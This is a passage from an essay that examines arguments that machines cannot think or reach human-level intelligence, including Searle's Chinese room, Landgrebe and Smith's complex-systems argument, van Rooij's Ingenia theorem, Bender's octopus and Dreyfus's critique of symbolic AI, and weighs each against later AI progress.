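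Penrose did intend his argument to limit what computers can do. In *Shadows of the Mind* he held that no computation could even simulate the physical processes behind human understanding, whereas Searle's argument allows for a perfect simulation that understands nothing. But Penrose attributed those processes to undiscovered physics, and a device that used the same physics might think. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thought may be a kind of computation, though not one that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) could carry out. Lucas also accepted that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to have a mind of its own, but said that it would then no longer be a machine in the sense he meant. That definition matters when he is quoted as predicting that engineers will fail.

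The argument still has supporters. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) cites both men in arguing against AGI, though it says only that arguments from Gödel's theorems "suggest" that mathematical insight goes beyond algorithms.

Mortimer Taube, an American librarian and a pioneer of information retrieval, reached a similar conclusion by a less technical route in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). He argued that digital computers can only carry out formal procedures, so they cannot perform activities such as translation, which depend on meaning and cannot be reduced to such procedures. Taube was right that nobody could write down complete rules for translating, but a program can learn to translate from examples without them. Turing had already distinguished the rules a person consciously follows from the laws that govern the person's behaviour, and a lack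 of complete rules does not show that there are no such laws.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, but they do not rely on Gödel. In *Your Book Review*, a contributor to the blog Astral Codex Ten picked the book as the best book-length technical argument against imminent, world-dooming AI. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain will behave. But the brain is a complex system, and nobody can construct such a model of a complex system.

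A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's technical sense, is non-ergodic, which means that averaging its behaviour over space and time loses information. It is also non-Markovian, which means that what it does next depends on more than the last step or two. In conversation, for example, a person's next remark may depend on something said an hour ago or on a childhood memory. Statistical methods learn from samples, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no sample of past conversations represents future ones.

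Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith's evidence shows only that nobody knows how to model such systems yet. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in the strict mathematical sense, and give the halting problem as an example. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, and they often write of what "any known type" of model or "existing" mathematics can do. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but deny that these could be powerful enough, partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), Smith says that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus and that "we are not holding our breath," which may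 be a reasonable forecast but does not prove that success is impossible.

A second objection is that a machine need not predict a brain to be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the errors in any approximate model of a complex system grow exponentially. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. This comparison supports the objection. Small errors in today's measurements make a forecast for a particular day next month worthless, but the same equations can simulate centuries of realistic weather, with storms and droughts much like real ones. Similarly, an engineer trying to predict everything a particular person will say next month would face the forecaster's problem, but a machine doesn't need to make such predictions to talk sensibly.

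Turing had used the same idea against the argument from the continuity of the nervous system. A digital computer could not predict the exact answer a continuous calculating machine would print for the value of π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator could not tell the difference. Rapaport gives the example of self-driving cars, which Landgrebe and Smith say need the reliability of a mathematical proof. He replies that human drivers are not that reliable, and that a car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than people do. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are beyond understanding.

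Conversation is the clearest test of their position. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that an AGI would have to master human dialogue, and that machine learning had succeeded at translation but could not be extended to dialogue "in its full generality". In their 2022 book, they add that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. They predict that computers will make mistakes such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or missing a pun. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and in July 2023 Rapaport wrote that it arguably did produce appropriate responses. Chatbots still make mistakes in conversation, so Landgrebe and Smith can maintain that dialogue in its full generality is out of reach. But people make mistakes too, so if "full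 generality" means never failing, no human has mastered dialogue either. If it means talking about as well as people do, the prediction looks much weaker than it did in 2019.

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith answered critics who point to AI's rising scores on standard tests. They argue that many of these tests are unreliable because the questions have leaked into the training data, the tests are badly constructed, or developers have optimised their systems for them. These problems do occur, and they are a good reason to distrust a high score. But they cannot explain a machine's success on a problem that nobody had solved before, because the training data could not have contained the solution.

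They also reject an appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. They have a point, since the theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists but not that training can find it.

### A proof about learning from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that nobody could produce a human-like program by learning from human behaviour in any realistic amount of time. Unlike Lucas, they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that such a program is possible in principle.

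They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The pairs contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A string of n binary digits describes each situation, s. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation s. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

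Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat that. The margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Suppose there are two possible behaviours in each situation, only one of them human-like, and n is 100. With a margin of 1/n², the program has to choose the human-like one 50.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method need only find such a program with some non-negligible probability.

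The Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. If n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. The theorem assumes that there are no fast methods for a large family of problems known as NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem known to be hard, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives examples that each pair a string of digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.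 Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it several times on these examples and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. She would know that a perfect program existed if the best one clearly beat guessing, and that none existed if it did not. She would have solved the hard problem quickly, so her method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. This is in effect a claim about both a method, learning from human behaviour, and a timeline. It leaves open the possibility that somebody will find a human-like program by another method or in the very distant future.

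Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof changes the meaning of D partway through. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. A method might learn well from human behaviour and still fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but doesn't settle whether a fast method can learn to behave like a person.

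Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, for instance, and writers mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can exploit such regularities. Image-recognition networks learn quickly partly because their design suits the structure of natural images. A learner would have no regularities to exploit if a cryptographic function had scrambled the answers, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that.

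Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks computers can already do. Its mathematics does not depend on the data coming from human beings, so replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, would prove that task intractable too. Neural networks have done this since 2012. The same reasoning would even make it intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or lighter than a certain average, which is trivial.

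This objection seems to refute the proof but not its conclusion. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he discusses how someone might repair the proof. One idea is that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes examples as hard as any in computer science. But people have limited memories and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the examples include what they write down, learning may become much easier. A repair would also have to define "human-like" precisely and show that no learning method happens to suit human data.

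Van Rooij and colleagues had already argued that Dr Ingenia's perfect data and free choice of method make her task easier than any real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard as hers. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways but may have made it much harder by requiring the method to work on distributions that have nothing to do with people. He also considers the answer that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. That condition still allows countless distributions that no human would produce.

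On a more modest reading, the theorem counts against a guarantee of success that would hold for every possible D. Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly attacking the claim that AGI is inevitable, and they argue that anyone who says success is certain must have a fast method that provably works. But an engineer can expect to succeed without a guarantee. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route is NP-hard in general.

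Van Rooij and colleagues' claims about existing systems are harder to defend. They write that today's AIs fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is only to do slightly better than chance. If the behaviour is a written reply, chance means typing random characters, and a chatbot gives a sensible reply far more often than that would. They can answer that intractability concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so success at today's level doesn't prove that AIs will succeed at the next. They also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Rigorous testing is good advice, but if every success is put down to poor testing, no success could count as evidence against their view.

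Guerzhoy also argues that if people are physical organisms that arose through physical processes, then such processes have already produced human-level language once. Anyone who believes that no physical process could do this in a reasonable time must either give up the usual conjecture about hard problems or accept that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the sweeping claim that producing human-level minds is intractable, but it is weaker against the claim about learning from examples of behaviour, because evolution had no human behaviour to copy.

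### Who these critics were

Few of these critics built AI systems for a living. Lucas was a philosopher, Penrose is a mathematical physicist, and Taube worked in libraries and information retrieval. Smith is also a philosopher, but Landgrebe founded the German AI company Cognotekt. Van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her co-authors' fields include computer science, neuroscience and philosophy.

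These critics have been slow to change their minds. Taube had little time to do so, as he died in 1965, four years after his book appeared. Lucas was still defending his argument in the 1990s, and Penrose maintained his conclusion in a long reply to his critics in 1996. In a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij treats the intractability of human-level AI as proved and does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. The publisher's description of the second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) says that its core argument "remains the same", and they upheld it again in October 2026. But their emphasis has shifted. In 2019 they rested their case on human dialogue, while the summary of their 2026 paper does not mention dialogue and says that machines will never manage cognitive behaviour in "open-ended, thermodynamically complex and non-ergodic environments".

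## Critics who deny understanding rather than performance

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published one of the most widely discussed arguments about whether computers can think. Unlike Lucas or Landgrebe and Smith, he assumed that the engineers had succeeded. He imagined a program that answered questions in Chinese as well as any native speaker, and argued that a computer running it would still not understand any Chinese. Turing's list had already included much the same point, under the objection from consciousness.

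Searle argued against "strong AI", by which he meant the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. People often count him among those who predicted that AI would fail, partly because many later writers use "strong AI" to mean human-level machine intelligence, so "strong AI is impossible" now sounds like a forecast about what engineers can build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle as trying to show that it is "impossible for digital computers to understand language or think", but readers tend to forget the word "understand" and so attribute to him a claim he never made.

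### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was responding to work by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story a man finds that his hamburger is burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could work out that he had not eaten it, because its programmers had supplied general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said that such a program understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle tested this by imagining himself doing the program's work:

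1. He is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters are just squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the characters in one batch to those in another by their shapes alone.
3. The rules also tell him which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the characters he returns answers, and the rules a program.
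4. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle concluded that a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean). He compared it to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which does not make anyone wet. In his view, perfect imitation does not prove understanding, because two systems could both pass Turing's test even if only one understood the conversation.

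He still answered "obviously, yes" to the question "Could a machine think?", because brains are machines and brains think. He held that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He thought experiments would have to settle whether another chemistry could supply those powers, just as they would settle whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. He denied only that running the right program could ever be enough by itself for thinking.

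### The systems and robot replies

Searle had tried the argument out on AI researchers, and his paper answers six of their replies. According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese.

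This answer assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland questioned this, pointing out that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even though we could not solve them ourselves. David Cole, another philosopher, imagined people outside the room asking in Chinese what the speaker had eaten for breakfast. The reply would not describe Searle's breakfast. Cole argued that if the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than the man, so the man's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence against that understanding. This seems right, but while it shows that Searle has not ruled out such a mind, it gives no reason to believe that one exists.

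Supporters of the robot reply grant that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle pointed out that they had conceded that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he returns move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and just follows the rules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head might be the wrong kind of connection to the world, so the example doesn't show that every connection would fail.

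Searle agreed that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe it had a mind, as long as nobody knew how it worked. He thought people should drop the belief once they learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

### Can anyone test the Chinese room?

Armstrong and colleagues draw three predictions from Searle's paper and the intuitions behind it. The first concerns a contest between a team of conventional programmers and a team using brain-like components, which in 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. The second is that philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people design better AI. The third, which they make on Searle's behalf, is that symbolic AI would fail. In symbolic AI, the dominant approach of his time, programs applied explicit rules to symbols.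 Its designers gave the symbols names such as "red" and "block" and, on this account, mistook the names for understanding. Armstrong and colleagues count the second and third predictions as correct because the field moved away from symbolic AI.

This gives Searle too much credit as a forecaster but is not quite fair to his argument. He imagined a symbolic program that worked perfectly, and said his argument didn't depend on the details of Schank's programs. The neural networks that replaced symbolic AI also run as programs on digital computers, so by his reasoning they understand no more than Schank's programs did. The prediction about philosophy was only that progress "may" help, so it could hardly turn out false. Today's language models came far more from data and computing power than from any theory of meaning.

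The contest between the two teams depends on the extra premise that understanding is hard to imitate without having it. Searle did not supply that premise. He wrote that to simulate anything, you need only "the right input and output and a program in the middle". Conventional computers have since passed the imitation game and brain-like components have not. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the conventional side had vastly more money. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the predictions extracted from their arguments, and Searle would have had good grounds to reject these.

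Searle once drew a practical forecast from his view. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's review of a book on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Searle wrote that the prospect of superintelligent computers rising up and killing people "is not a real danger", since they would literally have no intelligence, motivation or agency. This doesn't follow from the Chinese room. A program that could imitate a person perfectly could imitate a murderous one, and a chess program beats people without wanting to win. Searle conceded in the same review that consciousness makes no difference to winning at chess. He held that malice has to be conscious to be real, but even if that is true, a machine could kill people without malice.

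### Weizenbaum on what computers should not do

Searle took one of his examples from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had shown how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with similar programs. He set out his objections in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

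Weizenbaum's main argument in the book is that computers should not be given certain tasks, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them". His examples included the decisions of judges and psychiatrists. He allowed that a computer could make such decisions, and might get some right, but only on grounds that no human being should accept. He also urged scientists to avoid some projects, including automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it much easier to monitor people's conversations. Building a machine that does these jobs well would not refute his argument and, if anything, would make his warning more urgent.

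Weizenbaum's claims about what computers could not do were more limited. He saw no way to set an upper bound on a computer's intelligence, but thought this intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, because a computer doesn't live a human life. A program like Schank's might represent the literal meaning of an invitation to dinner, he wrote, but he found it hard to see how it could recognise a shy young man's longing for love. He added that this did not prove it impossible. Given a little context, a chatbot in 2026 will suggest that the young man is in love. Weizenbaum's example doesn't help to answer Searle's question of whether the chatbot understands that longing. Weizenbaum was plainly wrong about the cost of speech recognition, which ordinary phones can now do. He expected that only governments and perhaps a few very large companies would be able to afford it.

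### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller combined a claim about understanding with a prediction about performance. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for "natural language understanding", they argued that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn meaning. They defined form as the words as they appear on the page, and meaning as the relation between those words and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

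They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how B will reply, and one day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes building a catapult for coconuts, it can get by with vague praise. But when A reports that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with a few sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to suggest.

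The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* describes these scenarios as "illustrative, not diagnostic". That is the best defence of the argument, since its conclusion follows from a definition of meaning and would hold even if the octopus happened to give good advice about the bear. But in an appendix, Bender and Koller also tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with prompts about the bear and the phrase "Three plus five equals", and it responded poorly. They called the sum "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model that has learned only by predicting text.

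That prediction failed almost immediately. In May 2020, a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

The bear example is harder to judge. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, but their training data include a lot of writing about bears, while the octopus had overheard only two people who had never discussed anything of the kind. Developers also train chatbots on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so most chatbots are no longer pure language models. Bender and Koller's claim was about learning from text alone, and they allowed that a system might learn meaning if it had other data to connect with the text. In that respect they were closer to the robot reply than to Searle.

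### "Stochastic parrots"

Bender's next paper on the subject was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and the parrot is a language model that strings words together according to how likely they are to co-occur, without reference to meaning. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) summarises the paper as an inquiry into the risks of ever larger language models. The risks include environmental harm, financial cost, poorly documented data and text that misleads people. These are not predictions that the models will perform badly, and a model has to write fairly well to mislead anyone.

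The passage that introduces the parrot does make a claim about how language models work, and Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, examines it sentence by sentence. According to the passage, a model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind. Researchers can partly test the claim about the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small neural network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this internal board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Othello is much simpler than the real world, but the result is good evidence that a system can form a model of what lies behind a sequence from the sequence alone.

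Salvaggio defends a narrower interpretation, in which a language model's picture of the world comes from the way people write about it, and live train times only give the model more text. Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader harder to defend, because companies put so much effort into adjusting their models' answers to suit an imagined reader. In another post, *on flocks*, Salvaggio also backs away from describing AI agents as parrots. On the narrow interpretation, the phrase no longer implies that a model will fail at any particular task.

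In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, writes that the phrase was meant to name an error in reasoning: people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. This is a fair warning about fluency as evidence, but it doesn't address a model that solves hard problems, where the evidence for intelligence is that the answers are correct. Williams holds that responsible sceptics should not dismiss today's systems as stochastic parrots. That is good advice for anyone who uses the phrase to mean that the systems can't do much, though the 2021 paper was mostly about other things.

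Bender has not softened her position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and calls it an "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable. This is weaker than calling the assumption false, so it is not an impossibility claim. In slides from 2026, she still rejects comparisons between language models and people, and describes the models as "patently not human". Her latest statement, posted on 28 August 2026, introduces an article about how to leave an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" and move towards firm resistance to AI. Like Weizenbaum's main argument, this is about what people should do, and no improvement in the technology would refute it.

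### The examples of Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull

In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in *The New York Times*. They left open the possibility of human-level machines, writing, "That day may come, but its dawn is not yet breaking." Like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, they criticized a method, in their case machine learning from huge amounts of data. They argued that it differs profoundly from human thought and gave examples of what would go wrong.

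"The False Promise of ChatGPT" (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) said that language models "may well predict, incorrectly" that "John is too stubborn to talk to" means John refuses to talk, when it means that other people can't reason with him. Readers soon reported that ChatGPT interpreted the sentence correctly. Linguists have discussed this sentence for decades, so a model might have picked up the answer from their writings, but current models also handle new sentences of the same form.

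They also used the example of a falling apple. A machine might describe or predict the fall, they argued, but an explanation also covers why it happens and what would happen in other cases. They said machine learning doesn't propose causes or physical laws, so its predictions "will always be superficial and dubious". Any current chatbot can explain why an apple falls and what it would do on the Moon, although it could have learned this from a textbook. Mathematics is a better test, because a proof shows what must be true and what cannot be. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in no textbook, and Williams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic found it by working with Claude, the company's language model. The claim that machine learning will always be superficial now looks indefensible.

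Chomsky has long argued that people are born with a universal grammar that restricts the languages they can learn. The essay's most interesting claim was that language models have no such restriction, so they learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on altered versions of English. In some versions they shuffled the words, and in others they used rules found in no human language, such as placing a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions. Later experiments with other languages have given more mixed results, so the claim is doubtful as it stands, but a weaker form of it could be true.

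None of these results shows that language models learn as people do. A child learns to talk from perhaps a few tens of millions of words, while a large language model trains on trillions.

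## Dreyfus, Bar-Hillel and Lighthill on the methods of their time

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull criticised machine learning in 2023, when it was the dominant method in AI. Its predecessor, symbolic AI, had faced similar criticism decades earlier. The best-known critics were the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, and the applied mathematician James Lighthill. They had good evidence that the programs of their day had serious problems. They also predicted what later programs would fail to do, and these predictions are harder to interpret.

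### The comparison with alchemy

Dreyfus based "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" on a talk he gave in 1964 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He saw the same pattern in most branches of AI: early success with simple tasks, a burst of optimism and then very little progress. Translation was his clearest case. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation, but no program could reliably work out from context which meaning of a word was right. In chess he could find only one improvement in nine years: machines could now play on a full board instead of a six-by-six one, though they played badly.

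Dreyfus compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He also compared them to alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He pointed out that people did eventually make gold from lead and reach the moon, but only by working in an entirely different way, so both comparisons are about choosing the wrong method. In the rest of the paper, he went further and tried to show that the difficulties were permanent for a whole class of machine.

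### Three human forms of information processing

Dreyfus argued that people avoid the difficulties that defeat programs because they handle information in three ways that programs do not.

Dreyfus described fringe consciousness, the use of information that a person is only dimly aware of. His main example was a chess player's spoken account of choosing a move. The player first notices that an opponent's rook is undefended, then works out what would happen if he advanced a pawn. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". A computer can count out, but he didn't believe that the player had found the rook by unconsciously counting out thousands of possibilities, because a player who could do that would have no reason to stop at the rook and continue slowly and consciously.

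Outside chess, the number of facts that might matter has no limit. Someone betting on a horse usually needs only its age, jockey and past results, but the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner could decide the race. A computer that checked every such fact would never finish, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a long and angry rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), which he never finished. He replied that people also overlook decisive facts and sometimes do worse than another intelligent person. He called Dreyfus's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy" because it holds machines to a standard that no human meets. This is a good answer to the claim that machines must be inferior,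 but it doesn't explain how people ignore thousands of irrelevant facts without examining each one. AI researchers struggled with that problem for decades.

The second ability was telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic puzzles. The puzzles had twelve rules, of which they classed eight as essential and four as inessential. Dreyfus observed that they had done this before the programming began, so human beings had supplied the insight. A second program written to classify the rules would need its own way of recognising what was essential, and so on without end. Dreyfus also denied that a machine could learn to make the distinction, because he thought nobody could learn from experience without already being able to make it. Neural networks have since shown that this is wrong, as they begin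 with random settings and learn from examples which features matter.

Dreyfus called the third ability ambiguity tolerance. "Stand near me" means something very different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at a nuclear weapons laboratory. People make the meaning as precise as the situation requires and leave the rest vague. Dreyfus argued that a computer needs everything to be definite. But the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words, so the computer could not determine what any word means without first determining what the others mean.

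Papert replied with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. The value of each unknown depends on the other, but a schoolchild can find both (100 and 1). The example shows that mutual dependence need not make a problem unsolvable, although sentences are much less tidy than equations. A modern language model handles the problem in a way closer to Dreyfus's description of people. It represents each word as a long list of numbers and repeatedly revises all the lists in light of one another, so it doesn't have to settle the meaning of one word before working on the rest.

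Dreyfus thought that recognising complicated patterns required all three abilities at once. People can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, even if no feature is common to all his paintings. The programs of 1965 worked from lists of features, and he doubted that any list would be long enough.

### What Dreyfus thought computers could do

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas by how much each depends on these human abilities. He complained that AI researchers treated intelligence as a single scale, and so took success in the easy areas as a sign that they would succeed in the others.

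| Area | Some of his examples | His verdict on digital computers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic (simple memory and repetition) | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Routine |
| Non-formal (everyday activity that depends on context) | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | Ordinary software does all of these, with some mistakes |
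| Simple formal (exact rules and manageable calculations) | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page | Programmable | Routine; a computer proved in 2007 that perfect play at draughts leads to a draw |
| Complex formal (exact rules but too many possibilities to check) | Chess, go, proving theorems where no fixed procedure can settle every question | Programmable "to only a small extent" | Machines beat the best players and help to prove major theorems |

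Dreyfus expected that there would always be chess games that people could win and machines could not, because any rule that shortened the search might discard the winning move. He described this as only a practical objection, since a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without calculating anywhere near the whole game. It won by counting out about 200 million positions a second and judging them by rules that its designers had worked out with the help of strong players.

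Go has many more possible moves than chess, so speed alone was not enough. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It also searched ahead, but it used neural networks to pick out a few promising moves and to judge the resulting positions. This does the same job as Dreyfus's "zeroing in", and it ran on digital hardware. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading go program with a tactic that another computer program had discovered. Dreyfus was right that machines would have blind spots, but a machine can have them and still be far stronger than almost everyone.

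Proofs in number theory belong to Dreyfus's complex formal area, so the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond the "small extent" he allowed. Machine translation contradicts his classification even more clearly, because translation is a non-formal activity, and the table in his paper lists "None" as the kind of program that could handle such activities.

### All digital computers, or the programs of 1965?

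Computers now do nearly everything Dreyfus said they could not, so whether he was wrong depends on what he meant by a "digital computer". Muehlhauser thinks he used the phrase loosely, to mean a computer programmed in the style of symbolic AI, and so was claiming only that this method could not succeed. Muehlhauser adds that others at the time also used the phrase narrowly, including the mathematician Claude Shannon. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and warns that many later writers misrepresent them.

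Other readers take Dreyfus literally, as making an impossibility claim about every digital computer, whatever its program. The text gives them a lot of support. In his summary Dreyfus wrote that significant progress in the two difficult areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. He was blunter in a footnote on page 78, which responds to Paul Armer of RAND. Armer had asked for clearly defined tasks that only people could do so far but that machines might one day manage. Dreyfus suggested the activities in his non-formal area, and added that "such machines could not be digital computers". Elsewhere he wrote that a digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity "by definition", which would mean that a better program could not help.

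Some passages look more favourable to Muehlhauser, but they show that Dreyfus was unsure where the limit lay, not that he was thinking only of symbolic AI. Dreyfus wrote that only experiments could determine how far faster machines and cleverer programs would push back the frontier, but he also wrote that a boundary exists, "near or far off". On the last pages he contrasted the machines he hoped for with "present digital computers", as if future ones might be different, but the machines he recommended for the long run were explicitly non-digital.

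His discussion of simulating the brain is stronger evidence for the literal interpretation. He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate it. But he argued that nobody could do this in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. If he had meant to attack only symbolic programs, he would not have needed to rule out such a simulation, which is a different kind of program.

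Dreyfus largely clarified his position in a 1967 article quoted by Papert. He claimed that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer". He did not extend this claim to every computer, since the brain obviously produces intelligent behaviour. Muehlhauser's interpretation therefore describes what Dreyfus's arguments support better than it describes what Dreyfus claimed. Nearly all of Dreyfus's evidence came from programs that searched through possibilities or checked lists of features, but he took their failure as evidence about the machines they ran on.

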